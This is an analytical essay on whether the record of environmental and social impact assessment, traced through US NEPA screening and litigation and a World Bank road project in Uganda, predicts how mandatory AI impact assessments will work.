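# Does the record of environmental and social impact assessment predict how mandatory AI impact assessments will work?

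## What impact assessments are, and how one record could predict another

An impact assessment is a written study, carried out before the decision to go ahead, of the effects that a proposed project or system is likely to have on people or the environment. The oldest legal form is the environmental impact assessment (EIA), which the developer of a mine, road, dam or other physical project must complete before a public authority will approve the project. Development lenders use a broader version, the environmental and social impact assessment (ESIA), which adds effects on communities, such as resettlement and safety. More recently, governments have started to ask for comparable studies from organisations that use AI or other automated systems to make decisions about people, and "AI impact assessment" is the general term for any such study that the law requires. As of December 2026, authorities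 with such a requirement in their rules include the federal governments of Canada and the United States, the European Union, Colorado and New York City, though lawmakers have already postponed at least one of these requirements.

Environmental assessment has more than fifty years of practice, and researchers know a good deal about where it tends to fail. AI assessment has only a few years. Whether the environmental record can help predict how AI assessment will work depends on how an assessment works at each stage and who holds the power there.

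### How the model spread

Environmental impact assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act, which from 1970 required federal agencies to publish a statement of environmental effects before they took major actions. INTOSAI WGEA's *Environmental Impact Assessment* (2016), a research paper for national audit offices, dates the first laws in Canada, Australia and France to the 1970s, along with early systems in Colombia, Thailand and the Philippines. The European Community made assessment compulsory for certain types of project in 1985, and the World Bank issued its own directive in 1989. More than 40 countries had a programme by the early 1990s, according to Ortolano and Shepherd's *Environmental Impact Assessment* (1995).

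Morgan (2012), in *Environmental impact assessment*, searched a database of environmental law and found that by November 2011, 191 of the 193 members of the United Nations had either a national law or a treaty commitment that referred to EIA. Morgan searched for words in legal texts, so the count measures adoption on paper, and some of the laws cover only a single narrow sector.

Lenders filled part of the gap in countries that had no routine planning controls. The World Bank could require an assessment as a condition of its funding, but its share of funding for major projects fell in the 1990s, and many large projects went ahead with other funding and no assessment. The Bank's private-sector arm therefore met several commercial banks in 2002, which led to the Equator Principles in June 2003. Banks that sign the principles ask for an assessment before they finance a large project. When Morgan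 wrote, more than 70 institutions had signed, and the threshold for a large project was 10 million US dollars.

Congress had meant the published statement to hold agencies to a set of environmental policies. Morgan also notes the irony that other countries widely copied the statement but tended to overlook the policies.

### A quarry, from plan to follow-up

Suppose a company wants to open a 20-hectare limestone quarry beside a village in the EU. The company is the proponent, the party that wants the project to go ahead. The project falls under *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), as amended in 2014.

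The first step is screening, which determines whether a project needs an assessment. Every quarry larger than 25 hectares needs one. Below that size, national authorities decide, either case by case or by setting thresholds, so a company that wants a 26-hectare quarry has a motive to apply for 24 hectares instead. In a case-by-case examination, the company describes the site and the likely effects, and may add the measures it would take to avoid them. The authority then normally has 90 days to decide, and must publish its reasons whether or not it requires an assessment.

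If the answer is yes, someone must decide what the study will cover. This step is called scoping. *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice*, a 1999 statement by the field's professional body, the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), defines it as identifying the issues likely to matter and setting the terms of reference. The directive requires the authority to give an opinion on scope if the company asks for one, and lets member states require an opinion even if it doesn't. Suppose the agreed scope covers dust, blasting noise and groundwater, but not the lorries that will pass the village school forty times a day. The company's experts then have no reason to count lorries, so a parent who objects later will have to bring the traffic evidence herself.

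The company now prepares the report, or pays consultants to. It must use competent experts and describe the project, its likely significant effects, the reasonable alternatives it studied and the measures it proposes to avoid or reduce harm (mitigation). It must also supply a summary that a lay reader can follow. An effect is "significant" if it is judged serious enough to matter to the decision, and the company's own team makes that judgement first.

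Next the public gets at least 30 days to comment on the report, while all options are, in principle, still open. The authority reviews the report and the comments, asks for more information if needed, and writes a reasoned conclusion on the significant effects. Some places add a more independent reviewer. Ortolano and Shepherd mention the Dutch EIA Commission, which advises the deciding authority, and a board in Ontario that held hearings and made the decision itself, subject to the provincial cabinet.

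The authority must then take the findings into account when it decides, but it may still approve a quarry that will do serious damage. If it approves, it attaches conditions, perhaps a dust limit and a ban on blasting at night. Environmental organisations and villagers with a sufficient interest can challenge the legality of the decision before a court or another independent body.

Follow-up is the last stage. Member states must ensure that the company carries out the promised mitigation and specify how to monitor significant harm. In the village, this would mean a dust gauge at the school, someone who compares its readings with the forecast, and an authority that acts when the two differ.

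### A benefits system through the same stages

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, proposed applying this sequence to software. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) used the US environmental statement as a model for public agencies that buy automated decision systems. They wrote that it had by no means ended environmental damage, but had a reputation for making federal agencies more alert to environmental values and for informing the public. Under their proposal, an agency would assess a system before acquiring it, publish the assessment, take comments, give outside researchers access, and face challenge if it carried out the process badly.

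Imagine a regional welfare agency that plans to buy software to score applications for housing support. Caseworkers will see the scores, and low-scoring applications will get extra checks or be refused. In AI law, the agency is the deployer and the seller is the provider.

AI rules generally keep the screening step, but they have no measure like hectares to screen by, so lawmakers use descriptions such as "high risk" or "automated decision system". Reisman and colleagues wanted each agency to publish its own definition, but saw that a definition might be broad enough to cover a spell-checker or narrow enough to miss the system that assigns children to schools. The welfare agency could argue that its software is not an automated decision system because it only advises caseworkers.

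Scoping tends to play a smaller part in AI impact assessment. The quarry's authority can set the scope separately for each site, whereas an AI rule may fix the questions in advance for every system. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) describes the Canadian federal requirement as a checklist-style assessment. A fixed list is quick and stops an agency from leaving out an awkward question, but it will not include questions that nobody foresaw, such as whether applicants without a fixed address score badly because the software treats missing data as a warning sign. Reisman and colleagues wanted the assessment to cover not only the software but also its training data, the history of discrimination in the setting and the way officials read the output.

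The agency that wants an AI system writes its impact assessment, much as the party that wants a project writes the environmental or social one. The vendor holds much of the information the agency needs and may call it a trade secret. AI Now proposed that agencies negotiate before signing a contract, while they still have leverage, and require vendors to waive trade secrecy over tests of performance and bias.

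AI rules drop the public comment period more readily than any other stage. Reisman and colleagues contrasted their proposal with the assessment that European data protection law already had in 2018. They wrote that organisations did not share those assessments with the public and that the process had no built-in review by outside researchers. Without notice and comment, a housing applicant may first learn about the software from a refusal letter.

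AI rules differ widely on outside review. New York City requires an independent auditor for hiring software. European data protection law requires an organisation that finds a high risk to consult the regulator. Under other rules, the reviewer may work for the same organisation as the person who drafted the assessment.

The two processes differ most in who decides whether to go ahead. The quarry company needs a public authority's consent before it can dig, but the welfare agency can usually assess the system, consider its own assessment and switch the system on without anyone else's consent. In place of a permit, AI Now proposed giving the public a right to take a deficient assessment to an oversight body or a court, and if necessary to stop the system's use.

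Follow-up carries over to AI impact assessments mostly as a duty to update them. Reisman and colleagues suggested a new assessment every two years, with a lighter version where nothing important had changed. A vendor can change software overnight, so a forecast about it may become outdated much faster than one about a quarry. But the agency can record every score the software produces, which is far more data than most villages have on dust from a quarry.

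### What it means for an assessment to work

The company could complete all these steps and still build exactly the quarry it first planned, so specialists distinguish two senses of effectiveness. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, define procedural effectiveness as whether people carry out the assessment according to established expectations, and substantive effectiveness as whether it achieves its purposes. Those purposes are open to dispute, but they include at least better decisions and less harm. Research has concentrated heavily on procedure because, according to Morgan, it is easier to study. For example, anyone can check whether a report has a section on alternatives.

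Estimates of how much assessments influence decisions depend on the question asked. Cashmore and colleagues review a 1997 British study of 40 planning decisions. In 35% of cases, planning officers reported that the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation. But when the researchers asked whether the decision would have gone the other way without the assessment, officers thought so in only one case (3%). In 47% they saw no difference. In the other half, the decision would have been the same but the assessment brought other benefits, mainly information and material for conditions. Those benefits may still be valuable, since a dust limit can matter greatly to a village that gets a quarry regardless. A 1996 international survey had more favourable results, with 69% of respondents calling assessment very or moderately influential on decisions, but 170 of the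 324 respondents belonged to the profession's own association.

All these figures rest on opinion, because no one can observe what the company would have built without the assessment. Without that comparison, no one can measure what the quarry's assessment achieved. Comparing assessed projects with unassessed ones does not solve the problem, because screening sends the larger and more harmful projects to assessment. An assessed quarry may therefore do more damage than an unassessed one even if the assessment helped.

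Some of the effect also goes unrecorded, because a company that expects a hostile review may never file its worst plan. Ortolano and Shepherd count this deterrence among the benefits of EIA but concede that it is hard to document. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that it happens but think it extremely difficult to quantify. Practitioners' testimony probably overstates the effect of EIA, while a count of changed decisions understates it by missing plans that were never submitted.

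Applying the impact assessment model to AI brings the same difficulty. Reisman and colleagues describe how the data-analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. The city let the contract lapse after reporters exposed the arrangement. Reisman and colleagues argue that if the police had gone through an assessment first, the system would have faced a more rigorous review and possibly outright rejection. They may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened, and the British planning officers' answers suggest that outright reversals are rare.

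The burden of assessment, by contrast, is easy to see. In *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that reports for British offshore wind farms had reached almost 10,000 pages by 2013. They conclude that defenders of EIA have never shown that it is worth the time and expense. The paper is a self-described thought piece, and its conclusion is more telling because they want to keep assessment and redesign it. By the time it was published, Parliament had given ministers the power to replace England's EIA regulations with another system.

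### From a record to an expectation

The failures of one procedure help predict the failures of another only where the same causes are present in both, so it isn't enough for the two to share a name and a sequence of stages.

Timing is one example of this reasoning. Many environmental assessments start too late to affect the main choices, and Ortolano and Shepherd trace this to the proponent's incentives. They argue that a company sees little sense in paying for a study until the project is well defined and likely to win approval, and by then it has committed itself. The welfare agency is in much the same position, because it will not want to spend staff time assessing software it may never buy. If that incentive is the cause, AI assessments should often be dated after the contract, which a researcher could check by comparing the two documents. If most assessments turned out to come before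 the contract, then either the incentive was weaker than it looked or something was counteracting it.

In the cases where assessment did shape a project, Ortolano and Shepherd found a "control mechanism", such as an environmental agency, or citizens acting through the courts, with the power to block a project whose assessment was inadequate. Predicting how an AI rule will work therefore requires knowing whether anyone holds a comparable power under it, as well as whether the old incentives are present.

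Four cases from the environmental record, on screening, scoping, drafting by the proponent and follow-up, can each yield an expectation, meaning a checkable statement of what should appear in AI assessments if the pattern carries over. These expectations can be tested first against privacy assessments, an earlier use of the same model for digital systems, and then against the AI rules of the five jurisdictions. The four cases are not a representative sample, and choosing cases with well-documented failings makes failure look more common than it is. They can still show how a failure happens, which is what matters for the comparison, but not how often. Most of the available tests will also be procedural, such as how many systems an agency assessed, who wrote the document and whether anyone followed up. An AI rule could therefore pass all of them without making the housing applicants any better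 off.

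## The US National Environmental Policy Act: screening and the courts

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covers most of what the federal government builds, funds or permits, from building an interstate highway to repainting an office. No agency could write a full study of every such action, so the Act's effect depends largely on which actions get one. It also depends largely on the courts, because no federal agency can enforce the Act against the others.

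### Three tiers, and who chooses between them

Suppose the limestone quarry from the earlier example were on federal land in Nevada. The company would need approval from the Bureau of Land Management, which would decide how much study the quarry needed. The Bureau would have three options, described in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

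The lightest option is a categorical exclusion. An agency lists in advance the types of action that normally do no significant harm, and anything on the list can go ahead without further study unless there are "extraordinary circumstances". The Bureau's list includes snow fences and nesting platforms for wild birds. Energy Department officials told GAO that an exclusion usually takes them one or two days.

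A quarry is unlikely to be on the list, so the Bureau would probably start with an environmental assessment, a short study of whether the effects might be significant. If it concludes that they would not be, it issues a "finding of no significant impact" and the review ends. Otherwise, it must prepare a full study, called an environmental impact statement. It publishes a draft for comment that compares the quarry with alternatives, including no quarry, and then issues a final version and a decision. When GAO wrote, agencies had to invite comments on a draft statement but not on an assessment, so the choice between them also affected how much say the neighbours had.

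The agency that chooses the tier is often also the proponent. The Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, plans its own water projects. A private company that is the proponent may write the analysis or pay a contractor to write it, but the agency remains responsible for the content. The Environmental Protection Agency comments on every draft full statement, and it must refer any project it finds environmentally unsatisfactory to the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act. This check begins only once an agency has decided to write a full statement.

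### How few actions get a full statement

The Council estimated that about 95% of reviews were categorical exclusions, less than 5% were short assessments and less than 1% were full statements. These are the usual official figures, which GAO published in 2014. The Council relied on what agencies told it, and many agencies did not routinely count exclusions or short assessments.

Researchers have since made their own counts. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) covers decisions by the Bureau of Land Management. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), written for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes clean energy, analyses about 32,000 energy-related reviews.

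| Reviews counted | Source | Categorical exclusion | Short assessment | Full statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, estimate published in 2014 | GAO | about 95% | under 5% | under 1% |
| Energy Department, 2008–2012 | GAO | 95% | 2.6% | 2.4%, including supplements |
| Forest Service, 2008–2012 | GAO | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Bureau of Land Management | Ruple and Race | 63.1% | 36.5% | 0.4% |
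| Energy-related reviews, mostly 2000–2025 | Zapatka and Landau | 91% | 9% together with full statements | |

Full statements are rare in every count that separates them out. The share of exclusions varies much more, partly because agencies do different work and partly because they keep different records. The Energy Department and the Forest Service left some routine exclusions out of their totals, so their true shares of exclusions are probably higher. Ruple and Race found that exclusions made up 63% of all Bureau of Land Management decisions, while the share was 87% for the bureau's energy decisions alone in Zapatka and Landau's data.

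Many exclusions cover administrative tasks or research grants, and a research grant counts the same as a pipeline in these figures, so a high share of exclusions does not show that agencies are evading the Act. Zapatka and Landau found that larger solar projects were more likely to get a fuller review, which is what screening should do. They warn that their data cannot show whether an agency was right to use an exclusion in a particular case.

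Australia provides better evidence of avoidance of full statements. Ortolano and Shepherd describe the national system there between 1975 and 1985, when the minister who proposed a project also decided whether it needed a full statement. Ministers called for fewer than ten a year, only 4% of the proposals considered significant. That count excluded trivial proposals, so they can't explain the low figure. Citizens could sue only if a project directly harmed them, so few people outside government could contest a minister's decision.

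### Promised mitigation as a way out

An agency can also avoid a full statement by attaching conditions to a harmful project. Suppose the Bureau's short assessment predicts that the quarry's pumps will dry up the village wells. That effect would normally require a full statement. But if the company agrees to limit its pumping, and the Bureau predicts that the remaining effect will not be significant, the Bureau can issue a "mitigated" finding of no significant impact and end the review.

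The company and the Bureau both have good reason to prefer this. Between 2003 and 2012 the Energy Department's median payment to contractors was $65,000 for a short assessment and $1.4 million for a full statement. In Zapatka and Landau's data on low-carbon energy, the median short assessment took 10 months and the median full statement 33 months.

The village may also gain, because a limit on pumping could save its wells, which a full statement would not have required anyone to do. But the finding depends on a forecast and on the company's promise to limit pumping. Ortolano and Shepherd wrote in 1995 that few assessment programmes required proponents to carry out the mitigation they had proposed, and that few researchers had checked whether they did. If the company pumps more than it agreed to and nobody measures the water, the village could lose its wells without having had the full study.

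### What a court will enforce

A villager who objects can ask a federal court to review the Bureau's decision. How much she can win depends largely on Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council, a 1989 Supreme Court case about a proposed ski resort.

In the 1980s the Forest Service planned to permit a 16-lift resort on Sandy Butte, an unspoiled mountain in Washington State. Its full impact statement had almost 150 pages of text and 12 appendices. It predicted that development around the resort might reduce the local herd of mule deer by 15%, while the state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50%. State and local governments would have had to adopt most of the remedies proposed for areas outside the resort, such as zoning to protect the deer's winter range. An appeals court held that the Forest Service needed a developed mitigation plan before it could issue the permit.

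The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), unanimously disagreed. An agency must take a "hard look" at the consequences and publish what it finds, but it may then decide that other things matter more. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if that meant losing the entire herd. The Court wrote that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Act requires an agency to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, but not to adopt any.

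The Court still thought the procedure was almost certain to affect decisions, because an agency has to consider the harm before it commits resources. Publication also warns other people. In this case, the county could read about the deer in time to rezone the valley.

A challenger therefore has to find a fault in the procedure, such as the agency choosing the wrong tier, overlooking an effect or ignoring contrary evidence. According to a legal treatise that GAO quotes, agencies almost always win when opponents attack a reasonably complete full statement, but results are more evenly split when opponents complain that the agency failed to write one. Courts have thus been a more serious check on screening than on the quality of the finished study.

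In a case described by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the Department of Transportation had acted arbitrarily when it decided not to prepare a full environmental impact statement on a rule about liquefied natural gas, because it had not looked hard enough at public safety. Even when challengers win such a case, the agency only has to do the analysis properly, and it may then reach the same decision.

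### How often people sue, and who wins

Ruple and Race reviewed 1,499 court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and concluded that only about one NEPA decision in 450 led to litigation. Nobody had counted the decisions, so they estimated the total. An average of 513 full statements were published each year, and they treated these as 1% of all reviews, based on GAO's figures, to get roughly 51,300 reviews a year. One in 450 is best read as an order of magnitude, because GAO's figure was "less than 1 percent", which would make the total higher, and the 513 includes drafts as well as final versions, which would make the total lower.

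That rate is also an average across projects as different as snow fences and pipelines, and large projects are far more likely to face a lawsuit. Forest Policy Pub (2023), a forestry blog, quotes a study by Bennon and Wilson in which opponents had sued over nearly two-thirds of large solar projects, half of pipelines, 38% of wind projects and 31% of transmission lines. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* covers renewable projects above 20 megawatts and reports lawsuits against nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that had a full statement. The two sources differ widely on solar, but by either count a developer who needs a full statement should plan for a lawsuit. The Foundation for American Innovation, which wants faster permitting, accepts Ruple and Race's data and argues that they mostly support reform.

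Agencies usually win lawsuits under the Act. In 2011 they won a favourable judgment or a dismissal without settlement in 68% of 146 outcomes. Danko and colleagues count 31 federal appeals rulings on the Act in 2025. Agencies won 22, partly won 6 and lost 3. The Breakthrough Institute, another advocate of permitting reform, examined 387 appeals cases from 2013 to 2022, and agencies won about 80% of them, according to a summary by the National Association of Manufacturers.

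Appeals may not be typical of NEPA cases, however. *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, objects that most cases start in the district courts, so a survey of appeals covers only the second stage of litigation. The institute then published *The Procedural Hangover*, which covers more than 1,400 cases at both levels. Legal Planet called it an improvement but complained that its policy recommendations ignored the limits of its method.

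The meaning of the win rate is also disputed. Ruple and Race quote the Heritage Foundation's charge that activists use the courts to delay development. They answer that environmental groups have little money to waste on weak cases, and they cite an earlier study by Adelman and Glicksman in which these groups won 35% of their cases in the district courts and 27% on appeal, against 16% and 14% for other plaintiffs. Both sides have a point, because cases that succeed about a third of the time are hardly frivolous, but a developer who wins may still have waited years for the ruling.

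The outcome of a lawsuit under the Act depends partly on where and when someone sues. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, issued 231 of the 471 appeals rulings under the Act from 2006 to 2025. Adelman and Glicksman found that judges' party affiliation mattered most when the Act's environmental goals conflicted with the sitting president's politics.

### Changed decisions, or paperwork and delay

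Some of the best evidence that the Act had any effect comes from agency staffing. During the 1970s, more than 35 offices of the Army Corps of Engineers created environmental units, and the Corps hired several hundred environmental professionals. Ortolano and Shepherd report that many were there to write full impact statements, but some learned to influence the engineers and were able to stop or change damaging proposals. The Corps also rewrote its planning procedures to give environmental quality more weight.

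Hydro-Québec, a power company, changed in a similar way under Canadian assessment rules. In the late 1970s its environmental unit wrote statements for projects that the company had already planned. By the early 1990s the company had a vice-president for the environment and assessed projects while planning them. Both organisations faced strong public opposition at the time, so the legal duty was not the only cause.

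Individual projects usually gained less. Ortolano and Shepherd found that assessments mostly led to suggestions for mitigation and seldom changed a project's size or location, because so many started late. There were exceptions, such as the energy corridors that the Energy Department and the Bureau of Land Management planned across 11 western states. Public comments led the agencies to consider other routes that would avoid sensitive areas, according to the Energy Department's own collection of success stories. GAO concluded that information on the Act's benefits was largely qualitative.

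In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality advised that even a large, complex energy project should need only about 12 months for a full environmental impact statement. Ruple and Race cite the Council's later figures for 2010 to 2017, when statements took a mean of 4.5 years and a median of 3.6, and a quarter took more than six years. The Regulatory Transparency Project, a critic of the Act, claims that compliance commonly delays federal projects by five years or more. That does not fit the Council's figures, since more than half of full statements took less than five years from start to finish, and nearly all federal actions needed no statement.

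Not all of that time is delay caused by the Act, either. GAO points out that projects also stall because of funding shortages, engineering problems or local opposition. Agencies also carry out studies under other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, as part of the same review. But some officials told GAO that much work happens before the official start date, so the published durations may also understate how long reviews take.

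In 2023 Congress limited full statements to 150 pages and two years, or 300 pages and three years for extraordinarily complex proposals. Zapatka and Landau found that the average energy-related statement fell from 317 pages to 269 after the change, not counting appendices, and that 35% of the newer ones still exceeded 300 pages. Many of these reviews began before the limits existed, so it is too early to judge the full effect.

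Lawsuits account for some of the statements' length. GAO reports that agencies may try to write a "litigation-proof" statement, which the Council believes can add cost and time without necessarily improving the document. Bennon and Wilson also concluded that court review affects projects that nobody sues over. Ruple and Race, however, argue that strict deadlines and page limits could lead to more litigation, because agencies in their data that spent less time on their analysis were sued at a higher rate. This is only a correlation, and agencies differ in other ways. The Forest Service, for example, has to balance logging against protecting endangered species, and its decisions were challenged at more than twice the rate of any other agency's.

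Both sides agree that agencies change their behaviour because someone might sue. The threat of lawsuits probably helped environmental specialists get heard within the Army Corps of Engineers, but it also encouraged agencies to write more than readers needed.

### The cutbacks of 2025 and 2026

On 11 April 2025 the Council rescinded its regulations, which had set out how all agencies should apply the Act. The statute remains in force. Zapatka and Landau wrote in September 2026 that agencies had recently reduced their requirements for public and tribal input and for creating and applying categorical exclusions. Screening is therefore becoming easier for agencies that want to proceed.

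Court review has become weaker too. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil towards refineries in other states. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railway lines, wrote more than 3,600 pages on the effects, but it did not examine in detail the extra drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court ruled that it should have. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8-0 on 29 May 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*).

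Five of the eight justices joined the main opinion. They held that the Board did not have to study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway. They also held that courts owe agencies substantial deference on how much detail to include in an impact statement, and added that a court need not cancel an approval just because the statement is defective. The other three justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

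The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the decision corrects lower courts that had turned a procedural duty into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". The environmental lawyer Robert Glicksman (2025) objects in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the main opinion blamed the Act for delays and lost jobs without empirical support and mentioned none of its benefits. He also expects more agencies to split projects into pieces so that no piece seems significant enough for a full statement. Agencies have done this before, and courts have sometimes stopped them, but judges must now defer to any reasonable line an agency draws between projects.

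Danko and colleagues count 12 appeals rulings on the Act in 2025 after the decision. Agencies won 11 outright and partly won the other. Twelve rulings are too few to separate the effect of the decision from the agencies' usual success, but judges did cite it when they upheld narrow analyses. Appeals courts were already reluctant to cancel approvals. In three cases earlier in 2025, they considered how to remedy an agency's error, and each time they left the underlying action in place. In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear another case under the Act, after the Air Force had lost in the Ninth Circuit. Agencies have won all 18 cases under the Act that the Court has decided.

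### Two expectations

Deployers will probably keep most AI systems out of full assessment, because an AI rule can share two features of the US system. US agencies choose the tier of review themselves, and the top tier takes them far more time and money than the others. An AI rule has both features if it lets deployers classify their own systems and reserves the heavy duties for the highest class.

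A low share of full assessments would be weak confirmation of the expectation, because many AI systems are harmless. Finding software that scores housing applicants in the same class as a spell-checker would be stronger evidence. Other signs would be a deployer splitting one system into several small ones, or moving a system into a lower class by promising safeguards that nobody checks. If high-stakes systems reliably receive full assessments even though deployers do the sorting, the expectation is wrong.

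Assessments will probably change AI systems mainly where outsiders can sue. Where the rules let affected people or advocacy groups go to court, deployers are likely to redesign, postpone or abandon systems more often after assessing them, and to write longer, more defensive documents. Under other rules, most assessments will probably leave the system unchanged.

The evidence for this is only suggestive, because public opposition also helped change the Corps and Hydro-Québec, and no study compares similar agencies with and without the threat of a lawsuit. It also comes from projects that people can see, whereas a deployer can use software without anyone outside noticing. For AI, a right to sue will probably matter only where the deployer must also disclose the system and publish the assessment.

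## A World Bank road in Uganda: social harms left out of the assessment

Even a full assessment can miss the worst harm a project does if its scope is too narrow. In June 2011 the World Bank agreed to lend Uganda US$75 million, mainly to upgrade 66 kilometres of gravel road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal in western Uganda. The project's environmental and social impact assessment (ESIA) dealt mostly with land. The Bank cancelled the funding in December 2015, after finding credible evidence of at least three cases in which road workers sexually abused girls living along the route.

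### Who writes a lender's assessment

The World Bank lends to governments on condition that they follow its environmental and social rules (safeguards). The borrower, as proponent, prepares the ESIA, usually through consultants, and Bank staff review and clear it. For this road, the Uganda National Roads Authority acted for the government. Consultants wrote the first version of the ESIA in 2008, funded by the African Development Bank, which also paid for the neighbouring stretch of road. A Ugandan firm later updated it for the World Bank.

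At the time, the Bank sorted projects into three risk categories. Category A was for projects likely to cause significant environmental harm that was "sensitive, diverse, or unprecedented", and required a full study that compared the project with alternatives, including not doing it. Category B was for less serious harm, and Category C for little or none.

The updated assessment proposed Category A for the road, but the Bank later put it in Category B. The World Bank's *Uganda Transport Sector Development Project* (2016), an internal review of what went wrong, found no explanation in the files. The loan extended an earlier, larger one, and the reviewers suspected that staff had copied its category. They concluded that the road belonged in Category A because it crossed a national park and affected more people than the earlier project. Category B brought less money for preparation and supervision,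 and less internal scrutiny. Staff had a budget of $50,000 to prepare the loan.

They were also in a hurry because, according to minutes from October 2010, the Bank had to commit the money within its financial year. The final assessment dates from June 2011, the month the Bank's Board approved the loan, which left little time for the assessment to change anything.

### What the assessment covered

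The main social concern was the resettlement of an estimated 2,200 people whose land or homes were in the way of the wider road. A separate resettlement plan was supposed to list the people affected, their losses and what the government owed them.

More than 400 construction workers would also come to live near poor villages. According to the 2016 review, the assessment mentioned the possible effects only briefly. It noted that HIV could spread as the better road brought more trade and travel, and warned that workers' camps could become "hotspots for prostitution or illicit sexual relationships" if the contractor did not enforce a strict policy against fraternising. The proposed remedies were general, with little guidance on how to carry them out or what they would cost.

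The Bank's accounts differ on how bad this was. In the *Management Response to Request for Inspection Panel Review* (2015), managers wrote that the assessment had clearly identified the risk and that only the remedies were too vague. A year later the internal reviewers called the brief treatment of social risks a major shortcoming. The passages the reviewers quote support their harsher view, since they show that the assessment mentioned the danger but nobody had studied it.

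The danger was visible in official statistics, which showed that 24% of Ugandan girls aged 15 to 19 were pregnant or already mothers, and that 46% of girls married before they were 18. The World Bank's reviewers partly blamed the structure of its rules. Resettlement and Indigenous Peoples each had a detailed policy, while all other social effects came under a general assessment policy that was much less specific. Staff across the Bank therefore tended to concentrate on those two subjects, and the staff who prepared this loan saw it as a standard road project.

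Resettlement is also easier to study, because a surveyor can walk the route and count the houses. Whether workers will abuse girls is harder to predict. It depends on how the contractor disciplines its workers, how poor the girls' families are and whether anyone dares to go to the police, none of which appears in a road design.

The Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the World Bank, blames the failure particularly on the move to Category B. Elana Berger argues in its *How will the World Bank reform after its disastrous Uganda transport project?* (2017) that the lower category meant weaker requirements for assessment and monitoring. This is true but probably explains only part of the failure. Category A was itself defined by environmental harm, so a better-funded study could still have treated the workers as a side issue.

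### What supervision missed

The assessment had treated resettlement as the main social concern, so the Bank chose supervisors who knew about resettlement. They visited about twice a year, and until April 2015 each team had only one social specialist, who was junior.

The contractor, China Railways Seventh Group, was supposed to write a detailed plan for managing social and environmental risks before it started building. Construction started in August 2013. Bank staff asked for the plan three times from June 2014 onwards and received it in July 2015. The plan listed "potential increased sexual exploitation of young girls" among the project's risks, but villagers had already been complaining about such exploitation for seven months.

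The project also handled badly the effects that the assessment did cover. The resettlement figures were out of date, the number of people affected rose to more than 2,800, and construction began before all of them had received compensation. In June 2014 the Bank gave the project the lowest of its six ratings for social safeguards. It raised the rating by two steps that November, a few weeks before the villagers complained. A child drowned in an excavation pit, and a security guard allegedly shot and killed a thief, but the roads authority did not tell the Bank about either death. A wider assessment would not have been enough to protect the girls, because the Bank did not enforce the conditions it already had.

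### Who raised the alarm

On 17 December 2014, people from the town of Bigodi hand-delivered a letter for the Inspection Panel to the Bank's office in Kampala. The Panel investigates complaints from people who believe a Bank project has harmed them. The Bank created it in 1993, after an independent commission found that the Bank had failed to enforce its own policies at the Sardar Sarovar Dam in India. The Panel reports to the Bank's Board and cannot stop a project itself.

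Staff in Kampala opened the letter and shared it with the roads authority, the agency the complaint was about. The Bank later gave the complainants a telephone hotline for reporting retaliation, and it received no reports of any. The Panel did not register the complaint. The only reason given on the World Bank Inspection Panel's case page, *Transport Sector Development Project*, is that the Panel's rules require that managers first have a chance to respond.

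The managers' first inquiries found nothing. In January 2015 officials from the finance ministry and the roads authority met 83 residents, with police in the room and Bank staff observing. The residents denied that road workers were having sex with underage girls and wanted to talk about compensation, jobs and road safety. Bank missions in February and April interviewed about 85 more people, with the same result. Berger writes that investigators reportedly asked at large public meetings whether anyone there had been raped. She works for the Bank Information Center, a campaign group that helped to bring the complaint, but the Bank's own description of the meetings makes her account credible.

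The breakthrough came in May 2015, when Joy for Children Uganda, a local organisation that had done its own study of the abuse, joined a mission. The team talked to women separately from men and heard of two cases linked to the road. Bank staff had hesitated to work with the organisation because it was also lobbying the Bank about its safeguards. The internal reviewers called this hesitation mistaken. A third case emerged in November, after the Bank had brought in child protection specialists.

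An ordinary public consultation before construction would probably also have missed the risk. Residents had good reasons to keep quiet in front of officials and neighbours, and even in October 2015 one district leader tried to discourage people from raising the subject.

### What the complaint achieved

The villagers complained again in September 2015, and this time the Panel registered the case. The Bank suspended its funding on 22 October and cancelled it two months later, before the Panel's investigation had started. In its August 2016 report, the Panel found many breaches of Bank policy that had contributed to the harm, some of which was extremely grave. Berger quotes the Panel's remark that "building a road is never just about land acquisition, monetary compensation, and construction". Bank managers accepted that they had prepared and supervised the project badly.

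The complaint brought help to some of the girls. In Bank Information Center's *Creating a case that led to policy reform on Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), the campaigners report that the Bank provided a remedy for those affected and started a wider project against sexual exploitation in the community. But Berger called the early support sporadic, and the Bank Information Center has since acknowledged that some residents did not get enough. Many villagers were disappointed that the Bank cancelled the loan. Uganda kept building with its own money, and the Bank could no longer threaten to withdraw its loan.

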